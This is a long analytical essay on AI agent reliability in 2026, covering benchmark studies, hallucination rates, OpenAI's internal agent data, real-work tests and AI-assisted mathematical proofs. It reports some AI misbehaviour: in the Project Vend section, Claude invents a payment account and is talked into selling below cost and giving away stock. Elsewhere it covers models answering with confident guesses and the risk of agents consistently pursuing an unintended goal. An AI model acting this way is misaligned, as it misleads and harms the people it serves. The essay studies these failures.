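Two agents can each succeed 80% of the time and be very different to work with. One always fails at the same fifth of its tasks, which its owner can give to someone else. The other fails at random. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, set out to measure such differences. The group is at Princeton and includes Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote "AI as Normal Technology". Drawing on practice in aviation, nuclear power and car-making, they divided reliability into four dimensions, with twelve measures between them:

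| Dimension | What it covers | How the study measures it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same result, similar actions and similar cost each time | Five runs of every task under the same conditions |
| Robustness | Performance when conditions change | Five rewordings of every task; tool faults with 20% probability; changes to names and data formats |
| Predictability | Match between confidence and success | The agent's rating of its own confidence after each task |
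| Safety | Frequency and severity of broken rules | A language model's review of what the agent did |

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 assistant tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, the agent acts as an airline's customer service representative and can issue refunds or change bookings. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Excluding the faulty tasks made a difference, because an agent that confidently gives the right answer looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong.

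The study first appeared in February 2026. A revised version for that year's International Conference on Machine Learning includes models released up to mid-2026, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and corrects the original formula for consistency. It still finds that reliability has risen much more slowly than accuracy. Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, where the tasks are more open-ended.

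The dimensions of reliability improved unevenly. Newer models judge their overall chance of success more accurately, and they break fewer rules. But on GAIA, some of the latest models got worse at telling their own successes from their failures. Agents usually chose the same kinds of action from one run to the next but in a different order, and their results remained inconsistent. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a problem. The overall score leaves out safety, on the grounds that an average would hide rare disasters.

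The lack of progress on consistency looks worse than it is because of how the study scores it. If an agent succeeds in a fraction p of its runs on a task, its score for that task is (2p − 1)². Five successes out of five score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. But five failures also score 1. An agent that used to fail a task every time and now succeeds four times out of five therefore scores as less consistent, though any user would prefer it. Rabanser and colleagues chose this formula to keep reliability separate from ability. As a result, the consistency score can stay flat even while agents succeed every time on more and more tasks.

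Another way to measure consistency is to count only the tasks on which an agent succeeds in every run. This is closer to what a business needs to know before it lets an agent handle its accounts unsupervised. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, from the AI comparison firm Artificial Analysis, uses this measure for a data analysis test with 80 tasks, each run five times. An agent with an independent 90% chance of success on each run would score only about 59%.

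Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two benchmarks cover only a narrow range of real work, and that a different harness could give different results. Their study is good evidence that reliability did not keep pace with accuracy up to mid-2026. It predates GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so it doesn't show whether reliability has begun to catch up in the latest models.

### How agents go wrong

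Rabanser and colleagues found that many agents did noticeably worse on reworded tasks, such as a request to "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". The latest models were only modestly better. Yet most agents coped well when a tool timed out or returned an error, though one might expect such faults to cause more trouble than a change of wording.

Agents also lose track of long tasks. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long session fills the window, the agent has to replace its earlier work with a summary. OpenAI's launch page *GPT-6 Astra* acknowledges that each summary can leave out details such as why an earlier fix failed. An agent without that detail may well try the same fix again. To address this, OpenAI introduced an experimental feature that lets Astra keep notes and search its earlier messages. More memory may not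 be enough, however, because agents can also neglect information still in the window. The LessWrong post *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* describes how Claude often gets a clear description of a feature, works through further requirements, and ends up building something that doesn't solve the original problem.

The third common fault is confident guessing, and the leading models differ enormously in how often they do it. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* asks factual questions in fields such as law, health and business. A model can decline to answer. The "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions that the model didn't get fully right, including those it declined. In autumn 2026 the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon. The same firm put Claude Opus 5.5 at 50% in October and GPT-6.2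 Astra at 59% in November, both at maximum effort. To see how much this matters, imagine that each model answered 60 questions out of 100 correctly:

| Model | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers among the other 40 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 20 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | 24 |

A low rate is not enough to make a model useful, since a model that declined every question would score 0%. But the range shows that strong models don't have to guess this much. The rate can also change quickly, in either direction. In April Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. Google's rate has since fallen sharply, while Anthropic's has risen. In September Artificial Analysis found that OpenAI's rate had fallen from 92% to 51% between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. These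 comparisons are rough, because Artificial Analysis removed questions in October that had become too easy. Even so, they give little reason to think that guessing declines automatically as models become more capable.

### Random errors or a wrong goal

An agent that fails at random causes accidents, but one that consistently pursues the wrong goal could work against people for a long time, and would become more dangerous as it became more capable. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from a research programme run by Anthropic, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tried to measure which kind of failure is more common.

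They asked models the same question at least 30 times and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of the error, and variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. If the right answer is A and a model chooses B in all 30 attempts, its error is all bias. If it switches between B, C and D, much of its error is variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which runs from 0, when all the errors are consistent, to 1, when none are.

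Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks included science and general knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions about safety, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. In all of them, errors became less consistent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Long attempts were also less consistent than short attempts at the same question, though about equally accurate, so the fact that harder questions take more reasoning doesn't fully explain the result.

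Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall than smaller ones. Their errors were more consistent on easy questions and somewhat less consistent on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers but left the bias unchanged. An agent acting in the world can rarely use this method, because it can't repeat an irreversible action and average the results.

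Hägele and colleagues concluded that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a goal nobody intended. This is compatible with METR's finding that repeated runs usually agree, because METR records only whether each run succeeds or fails. An agent that fails all six of its runs in six different ways is perfectly consistent by METR's measure but highly incoherent by Hägele and colleagues' measure.

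*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a LessWrong post by RobertM, soon challenged the conclusion, pointing out that the measure is only a ratio. A system that almost never makes a mistake would count as highly incoherent if its few mistakes were random, though it could still be dangerous to anyone it was working against, while a broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. RobertM also argues that the results for model size tend to contradict the paper's emphasis. In another model family, Gemma 3, incoherence fell with size on four of the five groups of questions. In a reply, a commenter speaking for the researchers agreed that "coherence" had been a confusing word and that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for superintelligence.

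*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* questions the finding itself about long reasoning. A short argument may support only one or two of the possible answers to a question, while a long one can support more. If so, long attempts would vary more because of the questions, whatever model was answering. The experiments don't rule this out.

*the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the finding but argues that it combines three different problems. An agent may lose sight of information it was given, fail to look for information it needs, or understand the situation and still choose badly. As a test, the post proposes repeating the forgotten information just before the agent acts. If the agent then behaves well, its goals were probably fine and it failed because of inattention. The author expects most incoherent failures to be of this kind, but hasn't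 run the test.

The study's most important limitation, which Hägele and colleagues acknowledge, is that its tasks had clear right answers. They saw no meaningful gap in these tasks between what the models were trained to do and what people wanted. Where there is such a gap, they worry that other errors will shrink as models improve, leaving the wrong goal as the main source of failure. Christiano has a similar fear about training that rewards high scores. The study is therefore decent evidence about how the models of 2025 failed at difficult questions, but it does little to show that a much more capable system would lack a consistent goal.

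### What unreliability limits

How reliable an agent has to be depends on the cost of its mistakes. Suppose that each success is worth V, each failure costs L, and nobody checks the work. An agent that succeeds with probability p is worth using only if pV is greater than (1 − p)L, or in other words if

L/V < p/(1 − p)

A 90% reliable agent breaks even when each failure does nine times as much harm as each success does good, and a 99% reliable agent breaks even at 99 times. If a wrong payment costs a bank 200 times what it saves on a correct one, even a 99% reliable agent loses money. If a failure would be catastrophic, as in running a power station, the agent has to be far more reliable than anyone can currently verify.

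L is much smaller when a person discards the failures before they take effect. Rabanser and colleagues say this kind of review is why coding assistants became so popular despite their faults. They add that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable if it works alone.

Even a very unreliable agent can be valuable when attempts are cheap and a computer can check them. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of finding a proof each time it tries. The chance that 500 independent attempts all fail is 0.99^500, or less than 1%, the same figure that made a 500-step task look hopeless. Here the agent needs to succeed only once, provided that the checker can recognise a correct proof. In practice the attempts won't be fully independent, and more of them won't help with a problem that is beyond the agent. The advantage disappears if a person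 has to check the proofs, since reading 500 failed ones could take longer than finding a correct one.

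## How agents perform on real work

Unlike most ordinary work, a benchmark task comes with everything an agent needs, including the files, a clear goal and a program that decides whether the agent reached it. Lee points out that workplace tasks often depend on other tasks and other people. The goal may be unclear or change along the way, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good.

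Suppose a manager asks an agent for a faster version of the weekly sales report. A benchmark would specify the program, the data and the required speed. The manager may not think to mention that the finance team relies on a column nobody else reads. Someone who has worked there for two years would know this, but an agent has to find out, and may not realize it needs to. If it speeds up the report by dropping the column, it will pass any speed test but leave the finance team without data it relies on.

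Benchmark designers leave such things out because they need to give the same mark to the same work every time. But this makes a high score weak evidence of how well an agent will do in an office. The work people give to agents is better evidence. Very little data on that work was public until September 2026, when OpenAI began to publish figures on its own researchers.

### OpenAI's records of its own agents

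The September study covered coding agents that worked for OpenAI's research staff between January and July. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether the agent had succeeded in each session, and grouped the tasks by the estimated time a human would need. It left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain. This probably overstates the agents' success rate a little, because outcomes are easiest to establish for work that is easy to check.

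Success rates generally rose over the period, but more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the most recent six months needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI also announced that it had an "automated research intern" that could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Given how often people intervened in single-day tasks, human direction was clearly important.

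In November OpenAI published new estimates that counted only the tasks agents completed on their own:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that OpenAI had updated its method, so these figures don't simply continue the September graph. OpenAI also estimated success for different kinds of work between 1 August and 18 October. The table combines figures from OpenAI's summary, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Communication and analysis are broad categories that may include some of the narrower tasks.

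| Kind of work | Success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building training and evaluation environments | 29% |
| Writing inference and serving code | 25% |

Inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users, ranked at the bottom, which is surprising because programming is supposed to be what agents do best. The agents did well at watching a system and explaining what it was doing, and much worse at building things that other people's work depends on. Monitoring a training run is a narrow job with a clear answer, whereas serving code has to fit into a large existing system and run fast on expensive hardware.

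OpenAI warned that the improvement since March may partly reflect changes in what researchers gave to agents. For example, if researchers delegated only two kinds of work, monitoring and serving code, at the success rates in the table, then raising monitoring from 20% to 40% of the tasks would raise the overall success rate from 36% to 47% without any improvement in the agents. Changes in the mix of tasks could also have hidden some of the improvement. In September OpenAI reported that researchers were increasingly delegating higher-level and longer tasks, and people who trust an agent more will tend to try it on harder work. The agents very likely did improve, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell by how much.

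### Why people use agents that fail half the time

OpenAI's researchers value the agents highly despite their 46% success rate. In a survey of 101 staff, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the agents for three months. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) adds that 27 of 28 researchers would rather work with the latest internal model than with a mid-career engineer who had a model from 2024. These choices were hypothetical, but the agents had also changed how people worked. Several teams that held office hours to help researchers with failed experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one team stopped holding them.

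An unreliable agent can still be worth using. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours, and explaining it to an agent and checking the result takes half an hour. If the agent has a 46% chance of success, delegating the task saves the researcher an average of 53 minutes (83 minutes of work avoided, minus the 30 spent explaining and checking), even if every failed attempt is worthless. If explaining and checking took an hour and a half, delegating would lose time on average.

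Checking the agents' output is therefore a large part of the work of using them, and OpenAI's researchers complained about it. They called some of the output "AI slop", and work that looked finished could contain mistakes that took substantial effort to correct. Mathematicians at the company had a similar problem. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026), OpenAI released a large set of AI-generated results on 6 October, withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, and revised fourteen others.

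Anthropic estimates that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised. The estimate comes from an index that weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. Infobae reports that none of the tasks ran without any human involvement, so the 26% can't be compared with OpenAI's 46%.

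### Naam's case against the charts

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam used these records to challenge the best-known evidence for rapid progress. He asked how long a task could be before agents' success rate fell below 80%. The limit was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google, which published a similar chart for a single period when it released Gemini 4 Argon.

Naam then compared these with the horizons that forecasters derive from the Epoch Capabilities Index by the five-point rule. Those estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure, at roughly nine hours, and 41 times as long as Google's, at roughly six hours. The original *AI 2027* scenario was off by a factor of more than 100. He also found that the gap was widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than either *AI 2027* or METR's trend predicted.

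Anyone can make a rough check of this with OpenAI's published percentages. Two success rates are enough to fix METR's S-shaped curve. Taking 2.8 hours as the typical length of a two-to-four-hour task, and 5.7 hours for the longer group, gives these results:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

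The October figure for 80% agrees with Naam's, though partly by luck, because his includes an allowance for ambiguous requests and this one doesn't. At 50% success, agents on real research tasks improved nearly as fast as METR's trend since 2023, in which horizons double every 131 days, but at 80% they barely improved. Both sides can therefore find support in the same data, depending on how much reliability they require.

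The slow growth at 80% is a shaky result, however, because no task in the published groups was shorter than two hours, which makes a horizon of 13 or 16 minutes a long extrapolation. If agents had completed 14% of the longer tasks in March instead of 13%, the 80% horizon for that month would have been nine minutes, and it would have doubled in about eight months instead of 19. Naam had more detailed monthly data, but his trend covers only four months.

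### How much of the gap is real

Some of the 33-fold gap arises because researchers sometimes ask for things that are unclear or impossible, and because the agents' tools sometimes break. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for this and says that the uncertainty doesn't change his conclusions much. OpenAI also counts only work done without intervention, so if an agent asks what a vague request means, as a human contractor would, the researcher's answer may count against the agent.

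The human times matter more. METR's testers are new to each project, and Naam reports METR's estimate that an expert in the field could be up to ten times faster. The times at OpenAI and Google are probably those of people who know the systems well, so a task that takes 16 minutes there might take one of METR's testers well over two hours. Correcting for the full tenfold difference would cut the gaps to about 3.3 at OpenAI and 4.1 at Google. Naam is right that this doesn't close the gaps, but at that size they are no longer very surprising.

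The benchmark figures in the comparison are also estimates, and METR has not measured horizons for these models. The longest 80% horizon it has measured is about four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. That is 15 times OpenAI's figure and 27 times Google's. Using an older model favors Naam's opponents, but the comparison still suggests that the five-point rule could account for part of the discrepancy.

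The effect of task selection is harder to judge, because researchers don't give agents a random sample of their work. They may keep the hardest problems for themselves, which would make the agents look better than they are. They may also give agents difficult problems because trying takes little effort, which would make the agents look worse. The two companies' researchers may well choose tasks differently, so Google's lower figure doesn't show that its agents are weaker.

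As Naam acknowledges, *AI 2027* stated its forecasts in METR's units and said that times on benchmarks and in real work could differ greatly. METR also knew about the problem and has been adding messier tasks. Naam's criticism therefore applies less to these forecasts than to the many people who read a horizon of several hours as a description of what agents can do at work. Narayanan made a related complaint in AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the text of his July keynote at a machine learning conference. He said that the public tends to misread rising benchmark scores as a sign that agents are about to take everyone's jobs.

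Even a large gap would only delay the forecasts if it stayed fixed. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if the horizon on real work doubles every five months, agents will reach today's benchmark estimates in about two years. If it doubles every 19 months, they will need nearly eight. Naam's claim that the gap is growing therefore matters much more than its present size, but it has the least data behind it of any part of his argument. Another year of figures from OpenAI, especially for tasks of under an hour, would help a lot to show whether he is right.

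### Freelance projects and household errands

AI researchers are unusual clients because they know what agents are good at and do most of their work in code. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025), a study by the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tested agents on a wider range of work. It collected 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation, game design and data analysis, and gave agents the same instructions and files. Human reviewers decided whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work in place of the freelancer's. The best agent, Manus, met that standard on 2.5% of the projects. Many of the other attempts had unusable files, missing parts or poor-quality work.

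That result is consistent with METR's graph. The median project had taken a freelancer eleven and a half hours, and GPT-5, one of the models in the study, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Under Ord's half-life model, an agent with that horizon would have about a 3% chance of completing the median project. GPT-5 completed 1.7% of the full set. Much of the failure was predictable from the length of the work alone, even before considering that it involved drawings and video instead of code.

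The agents in that study date from 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to what agents can do now. Later evidence still points to a shortfall. In June 2026, *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* (Dunham, 2026) reported that agents rarely met professional standards on a newer Scale AI benchmark. Hong reached a similar conclusion after testing the newest models at Epoch AI in November.

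Errands are shorter than freelance projects but have more hidden traps. ShellBench, a test from November 2026, draws on more than ten million anonymised interactions between people and agents. It puts each agent in a simulated digital life with emails, calendars, receipts, out-of-date information and attempted scams. Leading agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta failed more than a third of their attempts, according to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*. The researchers ran every task three times, and even the top scorer, GPT-6 Astra, completed fewer than half of the tasks all three times.

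In one task, agents overlooked the need to collect a child from school 79.5% of the time. In another, they recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments in 40.3% of attempts. Both tasks take little intelligence, but the agent has to notice a fact that nobody pointed out. A clearly written benchmark task makes this unnecessary. About a tenth of the attempts that produced broadly the right result still broke at least one safety requirement, which a user who looked only at the result would have missed.

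Agents' poor results are partly due to the harness, the software around the model. Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored 56% in one harness and 38.1% in another. GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 in a harness called Pi but lost to it in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness. The choice of model generally mattered more, but a company could improve its results a good deal by using a better harness with a model it already has.

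### Agents that run a shop

*Project Vend* (2025) describes Anthropic's test of an agent on an ongoing job. Claude ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month, with help from the testing firm Andon Labs. The agent chose the stock, set the prices, dealt with suppliers and answered customers, while people did the physical work. It was good at finding unusual products, but the shop lost money. The agent gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, sold metal cubes for less than they cost, and told customers to pay into an account it had made up.

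Most of these failures could have been avoided without difficult reasoning. Claude could have explained why a shop should not sell below cost, but it was trained to be helpful and kept agreeing when customers asked for favours. To succeed, it had to keep aiming for a profit through weeks of friendly conversation.

Later in 2025, Anthropic tried again with newer models, better tools for tracking stock and costs, and a second agent acting as chief executive. The shop largely stopped losing money. Anthropic attributed much of the improvement to procedures, such as making the agent check prices and delivery times before it promised anything. But people could still talk the agents into bad decisions. When journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* tested a version in their newsroom, they persuaded it to give away its stock, and it ended up more than $1,000 in debt. Journalists tricking an agent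 for fun are a harsher test than ordinary customers, but any agent that handles money in public will meet people who have more to gain from tricking it.

### Code that passes its tests

Even in programming, an agent's work can pass automatic tests and still not be good enough to use. In early 2026 METR asked people who maintain open-source software to review changes that agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real repairs to such projects. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that had passed the benchmark's tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in the maintainers' judgments. Some of the code didn't fit the project's style, some broke other parts of the program, and some didn't properly fix the fault.

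The agents in that study had only one attempt. Human programmers normally use a maintainer's comments to improve rejected work and resubmit it, and METR cautioned that agents might do well if they had the same chance. The finding is best understood as a correction to benchmark scores, since a model that passes 80% of the tests may produce acceptable work on the first try only about 40% of the time.

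Yet agents are also doing software work on a scale few would have expected in 2025. StartupCafe's *Google anunță modelul de inteligență artificială Gemini 4 Argon* reports that Google uses Argon agents to help translate programs from C and C++ into Rust, a language that prevents many common memory errors. The projects range from core libraries with tens of thousands of lines to Zircon, the central part of Google's Fuchsia operating system, with more than 800,000. Another team of agents searched performance data from across Google's data centres for wasted memory and made changes that freed over 300 tebibytes, about as much as 20,000 laptops with 16 gigabytes each.

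This example involves the same company and generation of model as Naam's nine-minute figure. The two are compatible because translating a program is unusually well suited to an agent. The old program specifies almost exactly what the new one should do, including undocumented details. Engineers can run both on the same inputs and compare the results. The Rust compiler rejects many kinds of mistake before the program runs. The work also divides into thousands of smaller pieces, so an agent can fail at one, see the error and try again without affecting the rest.

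Google still puts the translations through automatic and manual audits, tests in emulated systems and further verification before they reach production. The agents do an enormous amount of work, but engineers give them the goal and a way to recognise success. An agent designing a new operating system would have no old program to compare with its own, and people might disagree for years about whether it had made the right choices.

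## Whether the present limitations will last

An agent that forgets why its last fix failed is evidence against the superintelligence view only if later agents have the same problem. Whether they will depends on what it would take to correct it. Some problems need only better software around the model, and others need more of the training that companies already do. A few may need a differently designed system, and people who think the most important problems are of this kind have the best reason to expect a long delay.

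A fault in the surrounding software held back GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, an OpenAI model from July 2026. It scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar video games, in a setup that discarded its reasoning after every move. OpenAI then ran it again, without retraining it, using two general settings. One kept the reasoning, and the other summarised old material instead of cutting it off. The score rose to 38.3%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

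### The case for a different design

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, is the best-known advocate of a new design. He left Meta to found a company that builds world models, which learn to predict what will happen in physical surroundings rather than the next word. In January 2026 he told the *Financial Times* that language models were a dead end for superintelligence. He argues that text captures little of the world, and that a system can't plan well unless it can predict the results of its actions.

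Marcus instead recommends a hybrid that combines neural networks with the explicit rules and variables of ordinary programs. If he is right that recent progress owes much to conventional software attached to the models, the industry has already moved partway towards that design, which makes his position a weaker reason to expect progress to stall.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training by trial and reward, objected in 2025 that language models don't learn from what happens to them. Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and the weights then normally stay fixed. An agent that works in a finance department for a year can search its notes from that year, but its weights are the same as on the first day. A human colleague would have improved at the job in ways that nobody wrote down. Nobody has yet shown whether longer notes and larger context windows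 can make up for the lack of such learning over months of work.

### Proofs that errors are unavoidable

Some critics argue that language models can't become reliable even in principle. LeCun has long said that a model producing text one piece at a time will drift off course, because the small chance of error at each step compounds. As with the earlier calculation for long tasks, this holds only if the system never catches its mistakes.

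*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) gives a more formal argument. It defines a hallucination as any difference between a model's answer and the correct one, and proves that no model can avoid hallucinating on every possible subject. The proof numbers the models and all possible questions, then constructs a subject in which the correct answer to question n differs from every answer given by the first n models. The first model is therefore wrong on every question, the second is wrong from the second question onwards, and each later model is wrong on all but finitely many.

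The proof is sound, but it uses a subject constructed only to make the models on the list fail. It doesn't show how often a model will be wrong about tax law or chemistry. It also applies to anything a computer could simulate, which may well include a human brain, and people can build bridges despite any such limit.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang, 2025) proves a result that is closer to practice. It applies to base models, which have learned only to predict text. Some facts, such as an obscure person's birthday, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

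Kalai and colleagues argue that this does not make hallucination inevitable in a finished product, because a model can decline to answer. They blame the way tests are scored. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank, so guessing never lowers the score. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some level t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each mistake. At t = 0.9 a mistake loses nine points, so an answer with a chance p of being right earns p − 9(1 − p) points on average, which is positive only when p is above 0.9. The leading models of autumn 2026 differ widely in how often they guess, which is much easier to explain by different incentives in training than by a law about language models.

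Even if some errors are unavoidable, they needn't limit what a larger system can do. If five independent attempts are each right 90% of the time, a majority of them is right 99.1% of the time, and a majority of eleven is right 99.97% of the time. Engineers have used this principle since the 1950s to build reliable computers and telephone networks out of unreliable parts. It works only to the extent that the errors are independent, because a majority vote can't correct an error that every copy of a model makes.

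### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025 *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and four colleagues at Apple, presented what looked like direct evidence of a limit in "reasoning" models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. The researchers tested the models on four puzzles whose difficulty they could raise gradually. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

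Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better on easy puzzles, but reasoning helped on harder ones. Beyond a certain puzzle size, both kinds of model failed every time. These failures looked worse because the models began to write less working near the point of collapse, although they had plenty of room left, and because giving them the solution method in the prompt didn't help. Marcus asked whether the paper was a knockout blow for language models.

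Alex Lawsen's rebuttal, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, appeared within days. The models had to write out every move, and the 32,767 moves needed for 15 disks wouldn't fit within the permitted length. Some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, yet the study marked the models as failing them. When Lawsen asked for a short program to produce the moves, models handled 15 disks. He had written the piece partly as a joke and later admitted to mistakes in it, but these objections were correct.

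They don't explain the whole result, because the models were already failing at around ten disks, which take only 1,023 moves. A small error rate may be enough to explain these failures. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time will complete ten disks 36% of the time and twelve disks less than 2% of the time, so its score collapses even though its accuracy on each move is the same.

In November 2025 Meyerson and colleagues, at the technology company Cognizant, used a small and fairly weak model, GPT-4.1 mini, to solve the puzzle with 20 disks. Their system made all 1,048,575 moves without an error. The software prompted the model for one move at a time, gave it only the information needed for that move, and took repeated votes until one answer was clearly ahead. The researchers supplied both the strategy and the division into steps, so the result isn't evidence of strong reasoning.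 But it shows that the collapse came from one way of using the models. Apple's study fairly described what the models of early 2025 could do in a single long answer, though it was a poor guide to what people could build with them.

### Training by trial and automatic checking

Tower of Hanoi has a convenient property, which is that a simple program can check every move. The same property explains much about where AI has improved fastest. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the method behind its reasoning model R1. The model attempts a problem several times, and a program gives each attempt a score r, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training then makes the choices in each attempt more or less likely according to its advantage:

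A = (r − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

Suppose that two attempts out of eight succeed. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has an advantage of −0.58. The model becomes more likely to do what it did in the two successful attempts. Nobody has to explain why they worked, and the process can run millions of times without a person grading the attempts.

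If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. A problem is useful for training only if the model can sometimes solve it. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 64 attempts have a 47% chance of including at least one success, but if each has a one in 10,000 chance, that falls to 0.6%. This may be why scores on some tests stay near zero for a long time and then rise quickly, since the model learns little until the first successes appear.

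When a program can't grade the work, companies use human ratings or another model's judgment. Human ratings are slow, and both human and model judges can be fooled. For some work, even a good judge would have to wait too long for the results. A bank that wanted to train an agent this way to negotiate mergers would have to run the same merger dozens of times and wait years to score each attempt.

### The Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis

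Mathematics suits this method better than almost any other field, because a computer can check every line of a proof written in a language called Lean. In 2026 AI solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians wanted to know whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time. On 8 September OpenAI proved that they do. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes about 10,000 agents that communicated with one another and found the proof 88 hours after the first ones started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to put the proof into Lean. The agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), about 13 million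 per agent. An OpenAI researcher put the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026).

People directed the agents and supplied the basic strategy. OpenAI's staff set separate groups of agents to prove and to disprove the statement. When a smaller group solved a related problem about fluids without friction, the staff moved agents off the other Millennium problems and gave them that solution. Later they collected the best ideas from each group and passed them to the rest. The strategy came from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had shown how to build a breakdown out of an infinite series of layers, none of which would cause a breakdown by itself. But the outside force in their construction wasn't smooth enough to meet the terms of the prize. Quanta Magazine credits the AI groups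 with that last step, which specialists had been trying and failing to take.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is harder to attribute to a human project that was already nearly finished. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked on it with Claude for about six weeks, suggesting directions while Claude developed the arguments. On 20 November he released the proof, which is 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean community confirmed it within a day. According to the community's joint statement, reproduced in IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想* (2026), experts had vetted the formal version of the hypothesis, two separate tools matched it to the theorem Alpöge had proved, and several independent programs accepted the proof. Two of those programs have themselves been proved unable to accept a false proof.

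Claude makes mistakes like any other language model, so a document of that length would be worthless without the checker. Because the checker is used, Claude's error rate hardly matters to the result. People working without AI may also have been close to a proof. Mathematicians are still working through a 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

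### Whether the skill carries over

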